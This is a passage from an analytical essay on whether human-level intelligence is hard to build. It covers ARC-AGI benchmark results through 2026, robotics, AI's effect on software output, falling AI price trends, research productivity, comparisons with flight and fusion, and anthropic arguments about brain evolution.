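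The polyester shirt question is the most telling case. Marcus knew of nobody who had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning, and took them as a sign that the field needed "entirely different sorts of tools". Pretraining on text later supplied most of the knowledge needed to answer them. In fairness to Marcus, he wanted to combine deep learning with other techniques, not abandon it, and leading models now do some of their best work by writing and running programs, which is symbolic reasoning of the sort he asked for. But the models learned to write the programs through ordinary training, without the separate design he had in mind.

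Some of Marcus's evidence is still a good warning about tests. In 2017 researchers added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering systems fell from 75% to 36%. The systems had seemed able to read, partly because of the test's name. Mitchell calls such names "wishful mnemonics". The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase in 1976 for labels like UNDERSTAND, which programmers give to a piece of code and then take as a description of what it does.

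### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test called ARC (now ARC-AGI-1) to get round this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little.

The first version remained hard for AI systems for about five years. During a 2024 contest the record rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests. That December OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75%. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The organisers checked that untrained people could solve every puzzle in it, but the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winner scored 91.25%, and four teams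 passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people new to the game, so blind trial and error earns very little. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human standard, which is the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

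The best verified scores for March and July come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores from September on come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal.

| Model | Date of result | Carrying forward only its own notes | Also keeping its earlier reasoning |
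|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

When it could keep its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but that advantage lasted less than six months. The model's notes show that it did this by writing a compact symbolic notation of its own for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. This looks a lot like the abstraction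 that Marcus said deep learning couldn't learn.

There are reasons to discount the result. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. The games used for scoring are not public, so nobody could train on them, but practice on similar games would help. Faisal also mentions a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is higher than the best contest score of 2025, though the comparison is rough because the puzzles were different. Nobody would call such a small network generally intelligent, so part of the test must be easier than its name implies.

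ARC Prize doesn't claim that a perfect score is general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never change and nothing in them happens by chance. But the scores do show that skill at unfamiliar puzzles, for years the standard example of something deep learning lacked, wasn't a lasting obstacle. It didn't stay expensive either. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) got 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open model run for nine hours on one workstation chip, and credits many complementary choices in design and training rather than a single decisive idea.

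### Robots

Moravec's paradox has held up best in robotics. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A household robot with that success rate on every task would complete five tasks in a row about 8% of the time.

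Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller, a separate network that has already learned to turn instructions into movements. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models are slow to issue each command, and that using them to steer a robot may be less reliable than established methods.

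Robots that learn from people have done better than expected. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a network learns from the recordings. One roboticist designed a set of household tasks to be too hard for robots with cameras and simple grippers, and robots beat it within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he admits he "wildly underestimated" them. He had thought that putting a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone.

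This supports the view that robotics is behind because it lacks examples. Language models had plenty of text to learn from, but hardly anyone has recorded the movements of their hands. If that is the main obstacle, companies can remove it by paying for demonstrations, one skill at a time or perhaps faster if skills transfer. That is still a real cost, and hundreds of demonstrations for one kitchen task is many more than a child needs.

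### Learning on the job and getting it right every time

Until someone solves continual learning, a language model can learn on the job only by keeping a record and reading it back. Its performance can depend heavily on what that record includes. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at its "low" reasoning setting scored 17.5% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.0% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an older model.

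The models were poor at deciding what to write down, but this weakness may be shallow, since a change to the surrounding software fixed most of the damage without any new training. However, the games end after a few hundred moves, so they don't test for the kind of knowledge someone gains from working in the same office for two years, which would fill many notebooks and is hard to put into words.

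Reliability is easier to quantify. The best time horizons of late 2026, up to 27 hours, are for a 50% chance of success. If success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about six minutes. This figure is rough because it extrapolates METR's curve well beyond the range with good data, but it suggests why a system can look superhuman in a demonstration and still need supervision at work.

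### More code, but not much more software

AI agents are most advanced in software, so any gap between doing tasks and doing whole jobs should be visible there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. New apps became more common in three of the four app stores they examined, yet total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

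Their explanation is that human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release, holds everything up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here just for illustration, the formula is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

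where $X$ is the code coming in, $H$ is the human effort at the next stage and $Y$ is what comes out. Start with $X$ and $H$ both equal to 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

This could be an example of the easy parts coming first, if writing code was always easier than judging whether it is good and whether anyone wants it. But the data would look the same if firms still make people do the later stages and haven't changed how they work. People may also not have used more apps more because their time is limited than because of the apps' quality.

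The headline comparison slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the fully autonomous agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140%. The data also miss software that companies write for their own use. Activity has kept rising since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.5 million public commits credited to AI in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but its count doesn't show how much usable software they produced.

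### Barriers nobody has named

People who think intelligence is easier to reproduce than it seemed can point out that AI keeps overcoming the remaining barriers, and faster each time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months, even though its designers knew exactly how AI systems had beaten the earlier versions.

Critics have been wrong about the limits of machines for as long as enthusiasts have made false promises. In 1967 Dreyfus argued that an arm controlled by a digital computer could hardly be fast enough for ping-pong, a claim that Papert ridiculed in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of its 29 table-tennis matches against people.

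The reply is that people can name only the barriers they can see. The named barriers are therefore not a random sample of all the barriers, which weakens the evidence that the fall of most of them gives about the rest. Minsky remarked that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", which suggests that the abilities missing from everyone's list may be among the hardest. Nobody in the 1950s listed recognising a face as a major problem. The next ARC test fits this pattern too. According to Faisal, it is due in early 2027 and will test whether models can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones, and its designers chose that focus only after models had nearly solved the previous test.

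The rejoinder is a good reason not to treat a finished list as proof. Taken too far, though, it becomes untestable, because a critic can always say that the real barrier is one nobody has thought of. Hidden parts of intelligence can also turn out to be easy. GPT-3, for instance, learned to pick up a task from a few examples without anyone setting out to teach it that ability.

If a hidden barrier matters for intellectual work, it must make some of that work go wrong, and people can notice the failure before they can explain it. Complete jobs are therefore a better test than lists of abilities. So far, models clearly fall short on jobs. They do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and most of the extra code never becomes a product. We would expect one deep barrier to cause the same failures in each new generation of models, while failures caused by many small barriers should shrink gradually.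 The failures have mostly shrunk gradually, even in robotics. But nobody has tracked AI through complete jobs for very long, so a barrier that affects only work lasting years, such as building up a new science, wouldn't have had time to show.

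## How does progress in AI compare with progress in other sciences?

Many fields have had years of fast progress. Some reached their goals soon afterwards, and others still haven't. Comparing AI with these fields gives some idea of what pace is normal and whether fast progress means a problem is easy. Three things are fairly simple to compare: how quickly costs fall, how much progress each researcher produces, and how long a field takes to get from its first success to its goal.

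None of these figures measures difficulty directly. A falling price shows how cheaply people can make something once they know how. Output per researcher shows whether progress takes more effort than it used to, but not how much progress is still needed. The time between the first success and the goal depends not only on how hard the problem is, but also on how long each experiment takes and how many people are experimenting.

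### The price of a test score

In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates since 2023. The lowest cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of the original ($0.53^4$), a 13-fold fall.

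Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

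The price of a given level of AI performance falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, with the lowest for the games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and the highest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

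According to Roodman and Bye, the overall pace is four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. They don't explain "times faster", and the obvious reading can't be right. If it compared yearly factors, the price of batteries would have changed by a factor of 13/18, or 0.72, which means that batteries were getting dearer. The figures do make sense as ratios of logarithmic rates. A technology that falls in price $k$ times more slowly than AI then gets cheaper each year by a factor of

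$$13^{1/k}$$

and its price takes $k$ times as long to halve. On that reading, the comparison looks like this.

| Technology | AI's speed relative to it | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a given test score | – | 13-fold (92%) | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 1.9-fold (47%) | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 times | 1.5-fold (35%) | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 1.15-fold (13%) | 5 years |
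| Electricity, to 1973 | 54 times | 1.05-fold (5%) | 15 years |

AI's product is less well defined than electricity's, though. A kilowatt-hour was the same in 1900 and 1973, but developers can tune a small, cheap model to a well-known test, so the price of a given score may fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. AI's figure also covers only a few early years, while electricity's covers a century. Even AI's slower rate, 4.7-fold a year, is more than twice the rate for DNA sequencing on the logarithmic measure, so the age of the technology probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

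Two readers of the summary raised further doubts. Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall in price may reflect a subsidy to customers. Another reader expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it also has to cover failed attempts, checking and the time of the person who signs off the work.

### Why other price studies find less

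Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that a given level of performance got 5 to 10 times cheaper a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price of a token, then measured how that cost changed over time among models with similar scores. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs, they estimate a 4.7-fold fall, but from only 13 data points, and the interval is wide enough to include rising prices.

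They also tried to separate better technology from ordinary competition. Anyone can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score from these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips accounted for a factor of 1.43, which leaves about 3.2 for better methods, including better data and distillation. The rest of the overall fall, a factor of about 1.15, would then come from thinner profit margins:

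$$5.3 \approx 1.15\times 1.43\times 3.2$$

The threefold gain from methods applies to running models, but it is close to the gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues found.

Meanwhile, running the top model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even as token prices fall. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond slowed to about half its apparent rate, while progress in mathematics and software slowed only a little. Companies that insist on the best model have therefore had to pay more, whereas the price of sequencing a genome falls every year.

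Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, arrives at a much slower fall by building a hedonic price index, a tool that statisticians use for products such as computers, whose quality keeps changing. In simplified form, it fits the price $p$ of a token to

$$\log p = \alpha+\beta\,\theta+\delta_t$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $\beta$ is how much extra a more capable model costs, and $\delta_t$ tracks how prices change over time at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. That is slower than DNA sequencing and only slightly faster than computing.

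The gap between 40% a year and 13-fold a year comes largely from what each study measures. Roodman tracks the lowest price for reaching a given score, while Zhu tracks the prices of all models on sale. Zhu's index also values an improvement by how much more a better model costs on the same day. A model one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 75% more, and the average model on sale improved by about one and a half standard deviations over the eighteen months. The index therefore counts even a large improvement as a fairly modest price cut.

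Zhu's estimate is uncertain. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025 when cheap new models went on sale, and the index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Models also appeared to have trained on the questions in six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models but reduced the estimated fall to about 29% a year.

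It is still unclear whether the price per completed task has fallen. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier version's result because the data can't distinguish a rise from a fall. The data contain only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from summer 2026, and include just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's data.

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely with the benchmark and score used. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that the cost of the cheapest run to solve 60% of a programming benchmark fell from $186.50 to $4.80 in eight months. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. The lowest cost of reaching a fixed test score has probably fallen at a record pace, but the evidence for a record across the whole AI market is much weaker.

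All these figures are about the cost of running finished models. The falling prices show that the first model to reach a given level usually uses much more computation per answer than that level requires, so its running cost is a poor guide to the least the ability could cost to run. They show less about how hard the ability was to create, because some of the cheap models were distilled from expensive ones.

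### More researchers, less progress from each

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists split the growth rate of a technology into two parts:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{number of researchers}\times\text{research productivity}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by a typical researcher's wage, so money spent on equipment is included. Its best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher adds less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

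Other fields show much the same pattern, as the economist Matt Clancy describes in What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose somewhere between 6-fold and more than 20-fold, depending on what counts as relevant research, while yields grew no faster. In medicine, each clinical trial or paper has tended to save fewer years of life than before. But cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods with roughly constant effort, and some companies became more productive at research. For the US economy as a whole, productivity per researcher halves about every 13 years, according to a figure cited in *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022).

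Tamay Besiroglu made a similar comparison for machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different people publishing papers in a field, and progress by results on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. Effort in computer vision rose about tenfold, but progress didn't speed up. The average researcher was therefore contributing less and less during the years when deep learning's progress in vision most surprised outsiders. The results were similar for language and for networks that learn from graphs.

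Outsiders can see a field's progress speed up while each researcher in it finds it harder to make a difference, because the number of researchers can grow faster than their individual output falls. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 30% a year, and a decade later each researcher achieves a tenth as much. If the field has grown to 10,000 people, the technology still improves by 30% a year. With 20,000 people, it improves by 60%.

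Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and efficiency in AI have each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency. Between 1971 and 2015, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 22 times while research effort doubled a little more than four times, which is about five doublings in transistors for each doubling of effort. On this measure, AI methods have been harder to improve than chips were.

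I wouldn't put much weight on that ratio. When effort triples in a year, many of the new people are still learning, and some are trying the same ideas as each other. The AI figure also covers only efficiency, which is one part of what makes models better. But the ratio is still evidence against the idea that AI has advanced quickly because good ideas are easy to find. A large part of the explanation is that the number of people and machines devoted to finding them has grown so fast.

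Economists disagree about whether falling productivity means that ideas are getting harder to find. A cook who invents one new recipe a year expands a collection of ten recipes by 10% a year but a collection of a hundred by only 1%, even if inventing a recipe is as easy as ever. An essay in an OECD book makes the same point about crops, where constant effort can add the same number of bushels each year while the percentage growth rate falls. Clancy replies that researchers also get better computers and more knowledge to work with every year, so the same number of people should be able to sustain a constant percentage growth rate.

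This disagreement matters more for AI, because nobody knows the right unit for measuring progress. Five points on Epoch's index used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same year of research can look like steady growth on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon. Estimates of output per researcher therefore also depend on which scale is used.

Another objection is that researchers now work on other goals, such as drought resistance instead of yield. This is surely true to some extent. But for research productivity in corn to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at yield would have to have fallen by 83% to 95%, which Clancy finds hard to believe.

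One possible cause of falling research productivity is the "burden of knowledge": as a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers need longer to learn enough to contribute. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds evidence that this burden is growing in AI. It can't be very large yet, because some newcomers have made useful contributions quickly. The post also mentions that the burden might not apply to an AI system doing research, which could absorb the literature almost immediately.

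Research productivity has fallen in most of the fields that economists have studied, so its fall in AI isn't evidence that the field is close to a limit. Chips kept improving for more than four decades while research productivity in that field fell. But the fall does mean that judging how hard a problem is from the pace of progress requires accounting for how much effort went into it.

### Flight, fusion and meat from stem cells

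The New York Times suggested in October 1903 that a working flying machine might be between one and ten million years away. That December, Orville Wright flew for twelve seconds. Within two years the Wright brothers could stay up for more than half an hour. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919.

Aviation went from the Wrights' first short flight in 1903 to an ocean crossing in sixteen years, but that first flight followed a century of work. George Cayley had drawn the basic layout of an aeroplane in 1799, and Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights also had advantages that Cayley lacked. They could test wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel without risking a full-sized machine, and they tested about 200 in a couple of months. By 1903, engineers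 elsewhere had also spent decades developing petrol engines, mostly for other purposes.

Fusion power, which would get energy by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, has taken far longer. The United States exploded the first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. In 1997 a reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules out, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station sells fusion electricity yet. ITER, a reactor in France that seven partners agreed to build in 2006, isn't due to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

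For much of that time fusion research was making fast, measurable progress. Physicists track it by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. That product rose well over a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Someone who had seen only that curve could reasonably have expected power stations soon afterwards. But judging how close a field is to its goal requires knowing how far it has left to go, as well as how far it has come. Fusion physicists knew roughly what value the product had to reach, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for intelligence.

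In the 2016 post on how many ideas AI still needed, Karnofsky contrasted AI with the life sciences. Producing meat from stem cells would require several difficult steps, and slow experiments and regulation would clearly delay some of them. Karnofsky saw nothing on the list of AI's core unsolved problems that clearly required a long series of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain. The post gave cultured meat a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within twenty years, and the same odds to an extremely effective drug against many kinds of cancer, compared with 10% or more for disruptive AI.

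Ten years later that order looks sensible, even though making a burger sounds much easier than making a scientist. Diners in London tasted the first cultured burger in 2013, a year after deep learning's ImageNet win, and cultured meat still can't compete with ordinary meat on price. But Karnofsky's argument was about how soon each would arrive, and a problem can take a long time just because each step is slow.

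### How AI can move fast even if intelligence is hard

Suppose a problem takes $n$ attempts to solve, each attempt takes a time $\tau$, and people can make $m$ attempts at once. The total time is roughly

$$T\approx\frac{n\,\tau}{m}$$

Suppose 100 teams are working on a problem that takes 10,000 attempts to solve. If each attempt takes a day, they finish in 100 days. If each takes three months because cells have to grow, they need 25 years. The same number of ideas fail in both cases, so the difference in speed doesn't show that either problem is deeper.

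AI researchers can often test an idea in hours or days by training a small network. Fusion researchers may wait decades for a new machine, and drug developers have to follow patients for years. Most small AI experiments also need no permission and put nobody in danger.

Results in AI are easy to copy as well. A trained network is a file, and anyone who has the file can run the same network. A biologist who wants to repeat a colleague's cell culture has to grow the cells again, and the new culture may fail for reasons nobody wrote down. When a company such as DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, other groups can start from that model. Even when a company keeps its weights secret, competitors may be able to train on its model's answers.

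AI also got its early hardware cheaply, because others had paid to develop it. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 trained for about six days on two graphics cards designed for video games. The chip researchers whose growing numbers Bloom and colleagues counted made those cards possible, but Besiroglu's count of people writing machine-learning papers leaves them out. A full account of the effort behind deep learning would include some of their work. The web, which supplied the text, is a similar case. AI no longer gets much of this benefit, because it is now the main market for the most advanced chips and its customers pay for their development.

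Spending on AI has also grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The ITER fusion reactor is usually estimated to cost more than €20 billion, spread over several decades and many governments. Anthropic would spend that much in less than a year at its third-quarter rate. Part of the reason is that customers already pay for unfinished AI, whereas a half-built fusion reactor produces nothing to sell.

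These advantages explain a lot of the difference between AI and fusion, but not all of them explain why AI sped up when it did. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s could also test a program without waiting for cells to grow, and copy it perfectly once it worked, but their programs still broke down outside narrow tasks. The hardware, data and method changed around 2012, and the funding changed soon afterwards. AI's own past is a better comparison than fusion because the nature of the experiments stayed roughly the same. That comparison suggests that deep learning made a real difference, but it doesn't show how much of that difference came from the method and how much from the compute it needed.

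AI experiments are quick partly because people can study intelligence on a computer. This reflects the nature of the problem as well as the people working on it, so the speed isn't mere luck. If difficulty means research effort, a problem whose failed experiments cost a few dollars each is easier than one whose failures cost a billion, even if both need the same number of ideas.

The advantage may shrink, though. The largest training runs are getting longer, and developers who want a model to handle month-long jobs will need to test it on them, which can take a while even if the model works faster than a person. Robots are limited by how fast they can move in the physical world. Testing a model that invents drugs will require clinical trials, which will take as long as they do for any other drug.

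## Does the evolution of the human brain show that intelligence is easy to produce?

Evolution is a closer comparison for AI than flight, fusion or cultured meat, because none of those involves building a mind. Evolution produced human intelligence through random mutation and natural selection, without the advantage people have of being able to plan.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns this into an argument with two premises:

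1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce it too, before long.

It follows that people can build human-level AI before long, which for Chalmers means within centuries. Hans Moravec had made similar arguments since 1976. He compared brains to birds, bats and insects, which showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the second premise combines the claim that intelligence wasn't very hard for evolution to produce with the claim that, if so, it won't be extremely hard for engineers.

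The claim about engineers needs separate support. *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of talk slides by Shulman, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern people. Evolution can only try small changes to what already exists, while people have theories and can make large jumps. But there are also counterexamples, such as birds, which nobody can build. Anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need evolution as evidence, because good enough engineers could solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

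The claim about evolution looks safer because evolution did produce intelligence. But Chalmers mentions that this may have taken "an enormous amount of luck", and Shulman and Bostrom show why that possibility is hard to rule out.

### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Suppose a million planets have life. Intelligence might evolve on 900,000 of them if it is easy to produce, but on only one if it is very hard. The inhabitants of that one planet would find fossil evidence that evolution produced them, just as the inhabitants of the 900,000 would. The other 999,999 planets would have no one to observe that intelligence had not evolved there.

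Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether intelligence is common or a freak accident, so its members can't use this fact to work out which is true. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone there to observe them. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ develops intelligence, and its inhabitants would still find that intelligence had evolved there.

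Most evolved traits don't have this problem. Bats and dolphins use sonar, for example, but people could exist on a planet where it never evolved. If one theory implies that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilisations and another implies 90%, finding that it evolved on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1. Shulman warns that an engineer who notices that evolution produced both sonar and intelligence might wrongly conclude that they are about equally difficult to produce.

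### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two main rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten and are asked how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails. So if you find yourself in one of those rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails.

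Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number exactly cancels this difference, so the odds become even.

On the million planets, SSA gives the result above, that the existence of human intelligence is no evidence either way. SIA makes the easy hypothesis 900,000 times as likely as it was before, because it implies 900,000 times as many civilisations. In the extreme case the factor is $10^{1000}$, which would overwhelm anything biologists could ever find. (SIA doesn't favour intelligence being as easy as possible, since people live on an old planet and see no sign of aliens, which would be unusual if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere.)

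Shulman's slides include an example that makes SIA look sensible. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should bet on tails. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who don't get a call can notice that they weren't called, but people who never exist can't notice anything. SIA also has the odd consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many people like themselves has to become certain of it.

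Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the rules. But it seems unwise to base a claim about engineering on a rule that practically settles the question before we consider the fossil record. Under SSA the fossil record matters, and it contains two kinds of evidence that remain informative despite the selection effect.

### Locks that all look equally hard

The first consideration is timing. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and by the estimates Shulman and Bostrom used, the Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. People therefore appeared about four-fifths of the way from Earth's formation to that point.

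The physicist Brandon Carter thought the late appearance of people on Earth was a sign that intelligence is hard to evolve. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared early. It is therefore probably much longer, and Earth was lucky.

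The same timing limits how many lucky accidents there can have been. Call a step hard if it would take longer on average than the planet has. The chance that such a step happens by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t$, so the chance of $n$ of them happening one after another is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the share that have finished by time $t$ is

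$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

With $t/T = 0.8$ and seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With twenty steps, only about 1% would, and with a hundred, practically none would. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps.

That limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with an example in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about the people who succeed. Those people typically spent between 15 and 20 minutes on each of the three slowest locks, so you can't tell from the times which one was the 100-hour lock. A lock that took a million years on average would also show a similar time.

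In this model, hard steps also tend to be spread across the whole period, hundreds of millions of years apart, so the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor are very unlikely to contain more than one. That is encouraging for AI if the earlier hard steps were ones like the origin of life or of multicellular animals, because engineers who already have computers can skip those.

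### What crows and octopuses show

Other clever animals provide a second kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of elephants split from ours about 100 million years ago, and those of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

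Learning, memory and tool use have appeared separately in different branches of life, which biologists call convergent evolution. Octopus intelligence, unlike ours, is fair evidence of how easily such abilities evolve, because people would still be here to study octopuses if octopuses weren't intelligent. If each ability had required a one-in-a-billion accident, these abilities would be very unlikely to have appeared several times on one planet.

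That still leaves some places for extraordinary luck to hide:

- **In the common ancestor.** All these animals inherited neurons from it, and Shulman and Bostrom describe nervous systems as having evolved only once. It may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes evolved in many branches, for instance, but they all use a family of proteins that was already there.
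- **Between crows and people.** No other species has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there tends to take over the niche of dominant tool-user and may drive its rivals extinct.
- **In the design of the brain.** Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to science.

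Convergent evolution makes it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to crow-like intelligence was extremely hard, but it provides much less evidence about the steps before and after.

### How much compute does a brain use?

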